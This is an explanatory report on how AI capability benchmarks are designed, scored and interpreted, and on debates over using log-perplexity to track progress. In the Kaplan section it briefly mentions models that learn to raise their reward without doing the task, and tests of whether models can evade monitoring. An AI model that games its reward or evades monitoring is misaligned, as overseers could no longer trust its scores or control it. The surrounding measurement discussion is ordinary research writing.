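# How AI capability benchmarks are built and which to use for tracking progress

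## What is an AI benchmark, and how is a score produced?

An AI capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for running an AI system on them and scoring its output. The result is usually one number, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly. Developers publish these numbers when they release a system, buyers use them to compare products, and researchers and governments use them to track how quickly AI is improving. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, automated benchmarks are a common measurement instrument and may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

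Most of the systems tested are large language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones ("benchmarking" might split into "bench", "mark" and "ing"), and it writes by choosing one token at a time. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that can operate software. A post-trained model given a single exam question answers it, whereas a model fresh from pretraining may continue with a second question, because exam questions often follow one another in the documents it learned from.

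### One exam question

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many models through the same tests, publishes its procedure for this one. Its software sends the model a question and the options, and asks it to reason first and then answer in the form "Answer: C". A short program then searches the reply for that phrase, compares the letter with an answer key, and awards one point or none.

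Only an answer in the required format counts, so a model that reasons its way to the right option and then writes "I would pick the third one" gets zero. Some weaker models have lost many points this way. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch's runs, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Epoch therefore runs most models through the whole set 16 times and reports the mean with a standard error.

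Like this example, every benchmark has four parts. The tasks are the questions. The harness is the software around the model during the test, including prompts, tools, memory handling, and limits on time and money. The grader decides whether an answer counts, here using an answer key and a few lines of code. The fourth part is a method for averaging the results. Changing any of these parts can change a model's score. Epoch measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose developer had claimed 65%, and it attributes the gap to differences in settings.

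### One coding task

In an agentic benchmark, the model uses tools over many steps instead of giving one answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, sketches an example in which a program's login has a security flaw that lets people in when the password field is empty. The harness places the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds the code, and gives it a description of the flaw and tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. When the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or reaches a limit. The grader then runs two tests on the edited program, one that tries to log in with an empty password and one with a missing password. The program must reject both attempts.

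The grader here checks the state of the program and ignores the model's account of its work. Anthropic likewise defines the outcome for a flight-booking agent as whether the reservation exists in the database, even if the agent's final message reports a booking. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports in Python projects, a fix also passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the ones that worked before.

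The more steps a test has, the more an evaluator can set up badly. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, left agentic tests out of its best-practice document, saying they raise further questions about how reliable agents are, how the software around them is designed and how the sandbox is configured.

### From attempts to an average

The usual summary is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. If a benchmark has two tasks and a model solves the first in three runs out of three and the second in one out of three, its pass@1 is 67%. Other scoring rules can give quite different numbers for the same behaviour. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of three attempts works (pass@3) is 98%, while the chance that all three work, which Anthropic writes as pass^3, is about 42%.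 Pass@3 is the more relevant figure for a programmer who can try several fixes and keep the one that works. A customer-service agent has to get every case right, so pass^3 is the better measure for it.

NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, separates two meanings of an average score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Readers mostly want to know generalized accuracy, but its error bars are wider because the questions in the set are only a sample. One model can therefore score clearly higher than another on the set without enough evidence to conclude that it is better at such questions in general.

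Models can also behave differently on two tests with the same average score. NIST examined two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. On word problems about small tables, the models' results were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question, but they did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether arguments were valid, their results varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question.

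### Graders

Answer keys and test programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but Anthropic notes that they are brittle and can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Free text is harder to grade because a correct answer can be worded in too many ways to list, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Many benchmarks still use a language model as the grader, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer must meet. A language model can grade open-ended work, but its grades can change from run to run, and evaluators have to check them against the judgment of human experts, who remain the standard but are slow and expensive.

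The choice of grader affects scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers and publishes a much-cited index, upgraded its grader models in August. Scores rose slightly, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

### Baselines, validity, saturation and contamination

A score means little without a comparison, such as a human baseline, which is the score or working time of people given the same tasks. A score of 60% on a physics test looks impressive if doctoral students score 65%, but poor if they score 95%. However, the same tasks are not always hard for both people and models. Across 22 models, NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty labels GPQA Diamond's questions received from its question writers and how difficult the questions were for the models.

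Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers or users say it measures. Yi-34B-Chat's 15% is a small failure of construct validity, since a score for scientific knowledge partly reflected whether the model followed a formatting rule. A medical test made only of textbook questions would have a larger problem as a measure of the ability to treat patients, which takes more than recall.

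A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close together, usually near the maximum, that their scores no longer show which is better. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September for this reason.

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data includes its tasks or their answers, as if a pupil had seen the exam paper beforehand. Epoch warns of this particularly for MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems, because developers have trained many models on material that may overlap with it. Epoch also puts a CAPTCHA in front of its test logs to stop bots from collecting them for future training.

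### The range of benchmarks

Benchmarks differ most in how closely their tasks resemble real work. More realistic tasks cost more to build and run, and grading them tends to depend more on judgement.

Text prediction is the type of benchmark least like real work. It measures log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the true next token of a text. Lower scores are better. A model that gave the true token a probability of 50% every time would score 0.69 in natural logarithms, and one that gave it 10% would score 2.30. Nobody has to write questions or judge answers, because the text already contains the correct tokens.

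Most exam questions and puzzles have a definite right answer. They often need only one reply each, so a test can include thousands. Coding and computer-use tasks are closer to the work people do at a desk. Terminal-Bench includes tasks such as building the Linux kernel from source code. OSWorld gives the model control of an operating system, then uses scripts to inspect files, application settings and database contents. A program can still grade these tasks, but someone has to write separate checks for each one, and the model's many steps cost money.

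Paid work is harder to grade. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations and requires the model to hand in files, as an employee would. Two competent professionals can disagree about which of two reports is better. Artificial Analysis therefore has language models compare pairs of anonymized submissions in its own version of the test, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

The last kind of benchmark grades tasks by how long they take people. Researchers record or estimate the time skilled people need for each task, then use those times to calculate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The pass-or-fail grading can be as mechanical as in any coding test, but the human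 baseline is expensive because it requires paying professionals for hours or days of work just to time them.

### A real case: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and this one is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. "Private" in the table means the tasks or their answers are not public.

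| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Attempts per task | Grader | Private | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces files for simulated multi-week business projects | 91 | 1 | Language models, using pass/fail checks and paired comparisons | Yes | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 1 | Program that checks the final state | Yes | 5% |
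| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | Language model, criterion by criterion | No | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of real open-source projects | 132 | 3 | Tests, plus a language model with a rubric | Yes | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical jobs on a command line | 66 | 3 | Tests | No | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out scientific workflows on a command line | 70 | 3 | Tests | No | 15% |
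| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | The benchmark's official grading server | Yes | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions or declines to | 3,000 | 1 | Language model with a reference answer | Yes | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | Language model with a reference answer | No | 10% |

Private components make up 60% of the index's weight, the first time they have been a majority. Models use tools in six of the nine components, and those six carry 70% of the weight. Language models do some or all of the grading in five, which together carry 60%. The index includes no text prediction and no measure based on human working time, which are the two ends of the range.

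The scoring rules differ a good deal from row to row. In AutomationBench-AA, a model earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but it scores zero on the task if it breaks a single guardrail, such as by altering something it should have left alone. GDP.pdf gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, so an answer that meets eleven out of twelve scores zero. Muse Wonder Full, the best model on it at launch, scored 33%. AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, with a weight of 10% for correct answers and 5% for avoiding false ones, so a model gets some credit for saying "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer.

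The number of tasks also affects how much each one counts. Each CritPt problem is worth a quarter of a point on the index's hundred-point scale, about as much as fifty AA-Omniscience questions. CritPt has forty problems, left from a set of seventy after the removal of thirty that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Removing them keeps the test from saturating quickly, but forty problems are a small sample of research-level physics.

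### Three uses of a score

Someone choosing a model needs results from recent, hard tasks that resemble their own, with every model tested under the same conditions. The Artificial Analysis index meets these needs reasonably well. When version 5 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and its GPT-6.1 Sol 55, each at its highest effort setting. Sol cost about an eighth as much per task as Opus. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon led on the office workflows and GPT-6 Astra led on the physics, so an accounts department and a physics laboratory might choose different models.

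An index is poorly suited to measuring progress over years if its makers keep updating the tests. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 63. In October, Opus 5's successor led with 58, a lower score because the company had replaced easier tests with harder ones in between. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 65 in November, but the two-point difference from August does not measure three months' progress. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which is meant to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

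A benchmark score is not enough by itself to predict real-world effects, such as changes in employment or the pace of research. AA-Briefcase resembles office work more closely than most tests do, with chat exports, spreadsheets and interview transcripts among its source files. But Artificial Analysis runs each task separately and offline, and the model can't see its earlier submissions or ask questions, whereas a human analyst would call the client. Whether a higher score on AA-Briefcase would raise a firm's output depends on how much of the job is made up of self-contained tasks, how long staff spend checking the results, and how much harm mistakes do.

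## What does skill at predicting text say about capability?

Log-perplexity, the most direct test of pretraining, measures how well a model predicts text it has not read. Engineers have used it for years to guide training runs, mostly in private. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed it as an industry-wide measure of progress, and other researchers began to debate how closely it tracks what finished AI systems can do.

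### How to compute the score

The evaluator takes a text that was not in the training data, known as held-out text, and feeds it to the model token by token. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the evaluator notes the probability of the token that really comes next. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

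Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading everything before it.

Suppose a text begins "Thank you for" and continues with three tokens, "your", "help" and a full stop. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity, and e^0.77, about 2.15, is the perplexity. On average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Confident mistakes raise log-perplexity sharply. If the model had given "help" a probability of only 0.001, the average would rise from 0.77 to 2.61.

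A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, by giving short codes to the tokens the model rates as likely and long codes to the rest. The ideal code for a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. As plain text, "your help." takes 11 bytes, or 88 bits, counting the space before each word. With the probabilities above, it would take about 3.3 bits, provided the recipient had the same model to decode it.

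### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose a second model's tokenizer treats "your help" as one token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.125, which is 0.5 times 0.25. It gives the full stop 0.8, as before. Both models then give the whole passage the same probability, 0.1. But the second model's score is averaged over two tokens instead of three, so its log-perplexity is 1.15 and its perplexity is 3.16. It looks much worse, although it predicts the text equally well.

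Bits per byte removes this distortion by dividing by the length of the text itself, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. For a text of B bytes:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ p_N) / B = L × N / (B × ln 2)

Both models in the example score 3.32 / 11, or about 0.30 bits per byte.

A model trained mainly on code will do well on code and badly on novels, whatever the unit, so comparing two models also requires the same test text. Microsoft made such a comparison in November 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in his newsletter, thezvi. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the data and already used the same tokenizer as OpenAI. Suleyman called the access a special case and said that other comparisons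 might need bits per byte and different test sets.

### Scaling laws

Developers trust this measure because it behaves so regularly. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss, another name for log-perplexity, falls along a power law as models get bigger:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

In this formula, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), N_c is a constant, and α is about 0.076. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, as long as there is enough data and computing power. Similar laws held for the amounts of training data and computing power. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data. Their formula adds a constant for the loss that no model can remove, because some text is unpredictable.

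These laws let engineers try a design on small models and extrapolate to a large one before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs. But a scaling law forecasts only the loss, so engineers still need other evidence to know whether a model will be able to write a working program.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI offered some of that evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The essay includes the log-perplexity of 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not post-trained. According to the Hindustan Times, the test text was a fixed, held-out snapshot of OpenAI's code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8.

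*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the chart using natural logarithms. On that reading, a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.69, 0.91 is 2.48, and 0.76, the level of one recent model, is 2.14. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the true next token rose from 37% to 47%.

Pachocki ties large changes in ability to these small changes in the number. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could productively use a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model at about 0.76, which began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results. He also argues that the measure stays useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks. Most modern tests would be far too hard for GPT-2,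 while the tests of its day were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. In a footnote, he cautions that GPT-2's and GPT-3's predictions of code are a poor guide to their general ability because of what OpenAI trained them on.

He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He argues that AI could soon speed up pretraining research, and that a limit on perplexity would still apply however much of that research AI was doing.

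Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Developers train on different data and use different test sets. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and it leaves out advances made after pretraining. Its lowest possible value is also unknown, because nobody knows how much of the test text is inherently unpredictable.

It is hard to judge how big an improvement is because the lowest possible loss is unknown. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same drop would remove about a quarter.

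### The acceleration in 2026

OpenAI's series falls slowly for more than three years and then steeply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the AI evaluation group METR, fitted a line with a single bend to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one at the later rate.

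The figure of seven is a rough estimate. A line with a bend has four adjustable quantities (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend), and there are at most 13 data points from which to estimate them. METR left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. METR's range for the figure is about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article.

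One possible explanation is that AI has started to speed up AI research. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks METR should have included a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all those improvements together and scale up quickly with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that it is the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

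If gw is right, the slow years and the fast months are part of the same pattern, and neither slope is a good guide to the future. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year.

Anthropic's data, which it published on 4 December, lend gw's account some support. Techkoll reports METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that OpenAI's loss being fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling, may partly explain the difference. A company that never stalled would have less to catch up on. But the two companies used different texts, so their curves aren't directly comparable, and some acceleration at Anthropic would still need explaining.

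### Could the bend be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz, who reports this in thezvi, doubts it but thinks it is possible. He notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

A small test set is less of a problem for ranking the models than for drawing other conclusions, because every model reads the same text and a stretch of unusually easy code helps them all. One company's codebase is a narrow sample even of code, and outsiders can't inspect it. A developer could also improve its score by training on more code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices through which pretraining may still improve. Training on more code would help programmers, but the better score would exaggerate progress in other subjects.

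OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, and larger vocabularies tend to produce fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 would hide some progress. The change came about two years before the bend, so it can't explain a steep fall in 2026 by itself.

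Microsoft's result is also evidence that OpenAI's recent models didn't score well only because their training data had come to resemble OpenAI's codebase. If that were the only reason, a model from another company should do much worse on the same text, but MAI-2 Base scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This is only one model, though, and its result doesn't help explain the steeper scores below 0.8.

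### What log-perplexity leaves out

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, but their scores on OpenAI's graph differ little. Anyone tracking progress by this score alone would have concluded that little happened between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz takes the graph to mean that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

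Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. They learn to write out long chains of thought, check intermediate steps and start again when an approach fails. Log-perplexity can't measure these skills because the model must predict the next token immediately, without first writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's data also comes from testing the base model, before reinforcement learning begins.

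Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this objection from inside a rival company. The scaling-law researcher is now Anthropic's chief scientist, and he still calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. To show why it makes a poor limit by itself, he set loss beside scores on a capability index, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

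| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability-index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their index scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but comes third on the index, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

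Kaplan also expects developers to get around a limit on loss, for example by relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task. IT之家 reports that he prefers a combination of measures, including benchmarks of the finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and independent auditors working inside the companies.

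These figures are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use loss alone. They are less damaging to Pachocki's broader claim that pretraining creates latent abilities and post-training draws them out. He says that GPT-4's base model could already use a chain of thought, and that this motivated the later work on reasoning models. If he is right, log-perplexity would indicate how much latent ability a base model has. But o1 and o3 show that developers may take a year or more to find out what a base model can be trained to do.

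The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break in its trend. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than the organisation's reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens, and the balance between these strengths has shifted over time at OpenAI. Both strengths raise benchmark scores, because benchmarks let a model write as much as it needs. If progress in reasoning slowed just as progress in pretraining sped up, an index could keep rising at a steady rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, which could be tested directly by comparing base models of different quality after giving each the same post-training.

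### Why smooth progress can produce sudden abilities

Even when ability improves as loss falls, the improvement may be sudden. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored near zero or near random guessing over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at larger ones. This seemed to mean that nobody could predict a model's abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

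Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step (−ln p) | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
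| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 70% is a large improvement, but it barely changes the last column. Going from 90% to 99% takes the model from failing most tasks to completing most of them, although the loss per step falls by only about 0.1. At 60% accuracy per step, an evaluator using a 50-task test would probably see no successes and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

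When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, they found that GPT-3 models' arithmetic improved smoothly as the models got larger. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

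Scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model's probability for the correct option rises from 0.30 to 0.35, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 0.32 to 0.40. Its loss on the correct answer has improved, but it still picks the wrong option and gets no credit. If the wrong option had stayed at 0.32, the model would have chosen correctly. Scores on a single test can therefore be erratic while loss falls steadily.

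The reply explains how a jump can occur without any sudden change inside the model, but the jump still matters. One false step invalidates a proof, and a program that is 90% correct is of little use to someone who needs it to work. Partial credit helps a forecaster who knows which steps a task requires and can measure the model's accuracy on each, but few people can list the steps of a mathematical discovery in advance. The independence assumption can also fail. Reasoning models learn, among other things, to go back and correct their mistakes, and a model that does this will do better than p¹⁰.

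Averaging over a whole text hides hard tokens in much the same way. Most tokens in a codebase are routine, such as closing brackets and variable names that appeared two lines earlier. If one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by only 0.0022, about a tenth of OpenAI's annual progress before 2026. Slightly better guesses about indentation could lower the average by the same amount.

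OpenAI's mathematical results at 0.76 are weaker evidence than they look. Pachocki presents new abilities as consequences of progress on perplexity. Mowshowitz accepts in thezvi that the results are real, but points out that everything about these models has been improving at once, so abilities would be expected to correlate with loss whatever the cause.

It is somewhat easier to estimate when OpenAI will reach the next range, 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at METR's recent rate, a year or slightly more at the four-year average, and about three years at the rate before 2026. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear in that range, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

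## What do exam questions and puzzles measure?

Log-perplexity describes a model fresh from pretraining, but evaluators most often test a finished model with questions that have definite answers. Some test makers choose questions that only experts can answer, which test what a model knows and how well it reasons with that knowledge. Others make puzzles that ordinary people can solve and machines can't, hoping to isolate what AI still lacks. Models scored about 5% or less on some tests of each kind when the tests were launched, but in 2026 the best models came close to full marks on them.

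### Exams for experts

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam known as MMLU. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. In the original procedure, the evaluator shows the model up to five solved examples and then the question, and records the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8% without having a group of experts sit the exam. They used 95th-percentile marks from the real exams where available and educated guesses for the rest. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored about 25%, no better than chance.

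David Rein and colleagues built GPQA in 2023 from 448 four-option questions written by people who had or were studying for doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other experts in the same field tried each question, and so did three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. The experts scored 65% and the outsiders 34%. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 of these questions, mostly ones that both experts got right and most outsiders got wrong. This selection favours questions that those experts happened to get right, so their scores on it would overstate what experts can do. OpenAI later gave the Diamond set to a new group of PhD holders, who scored about 70%.

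*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exam, built through a contest with $500,000 in prizes. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in more than a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Before submission, the organisers' software tested every question on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if all of them failed, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one succeeded. About 13,000 questions passed this check, from over 70,000 attempts. Two rounds of human review then cut these to 2,500 public questions and a private set.

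About a quarter of the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The rest require a short exact answer, which a language model compares with the answer key. The exam has no human baseline. One would be hard to obtain because nobody is an expert in all of its subjects.

Epoch AI commissioned unpublished problems from mathematicians for FrontierMath. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate to early-career researcher level, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a large whole number, and writers had to make the answer very unlikely to be guessed. The model can run Python code while it works.

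In 2025, Epoch held a competition to get a human baseline. Eight teams totaling about 40 mathematicians and other scientists spent four and a half hours on 23 problems with internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. Tier 4 didn't exist yet and has no comparable baseline. OpenAI funded much of FrontierMath and has access to most of the original problems, so the problems Epoch holds back are an important check on OpenAI's scores.

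### Correcting for guessing

On a four-option test, some right answers are luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its observed score S is then:

S = K + (1 − K) / 4

K = (S − 0.25) / 0.75

An observed score of 96% therefore means that the model knows about 94.7% of the answers, since (0.96 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.947. The correction is larger for lower scores. It reduces GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU to 25% and the crowd workers' 34.5% to 13%. By this calculation, GPT-3 knew about twice as many answers as the crowd workers, although its raw score was only 9.4 percentage points higher.

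The formula treats every answer as either known or a blind guess. A student who can rule out two of four options and then guesses will be right half the time, and the formula can't distinguish this student from one who fully knows fewer of the answers. It also works only if every guess is a valid answer. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, partly because of a formatting problem, and the formula would turn that score into minus 13%.

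Test makers can reduce the problem by offering more options, as MMLU-Pro does with up to ten, or by asking for an exact answer, as FrontierMath does.

### Wrong answers in the key

Answer keys contain mistakes. If a fraction e of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always answers correctly can score at most 1 − e. Several groups have checked these exams' keys by hand.

For MMLU-Redux, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues had reviewers check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, while others had two right answers, no right answer or unclear wording. The reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, though the estimated rate for MMLU as a whole was much lower. In 2025, FutureHouse, a lab that builds AI tools for science, checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published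 research. Phan and colleagues ran their own audits, in which question writers could reply to the reviewers. Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026.

| Exam | What the reviewers checked | Share with a problem | Highest possible score if every problem costs the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 questions | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, organisers' audit | 200 questions | 15.4% | 84.6% |
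| Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse's review | Just over 300 text-only biology and chemistry questions | 29% | 71% |
| FrontierMath | All problems | 42% | 58% |

The last column is a worst case, because a badly worded question can still have the right answer in its key. Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. Humanity's Last Exam reports a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18% of them. Counting a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. In several cases only one reviewer knew of something that settled the answer, such as a decades-old paper, so an auditor of questions this specialised can be wrong as easily as the key.

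Near the ceiling, a small lead can also mean far fewer avoidable errors. If the ceiling on MMLU is 93.5%, a model at 92% loses 1.5 points through its own mistakes and a model at 93% loses half a point, so the second model makes a third as many avoidable errors. A score well above the ceiling would be a bad sign, because the model would have to be reproducing the answer key's mistakes, perhaps after seeing them in training.

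### What happens when test makers remove the questions models can solve

The check against leading models helps explain why Humanity's Last Exam has so many disputed answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong answer key. If models solve 80% of the other 950, the check removes those 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers them correctly doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the exam.

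Human reviewers have to find wrong answers in the answer key. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were not expected to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The selection of questions for GPQA Diamond helps exclude wrong answers, because two experts are unlikely to agree independently on one.

Filtering against models also makes low scores at launch nearly inevitable. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, although blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone could score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o was one of the models used for filtering, so the exam contains few multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly. Its score therefore reflects how the organisers chose the questions and is a very poor measure of how much it knew.

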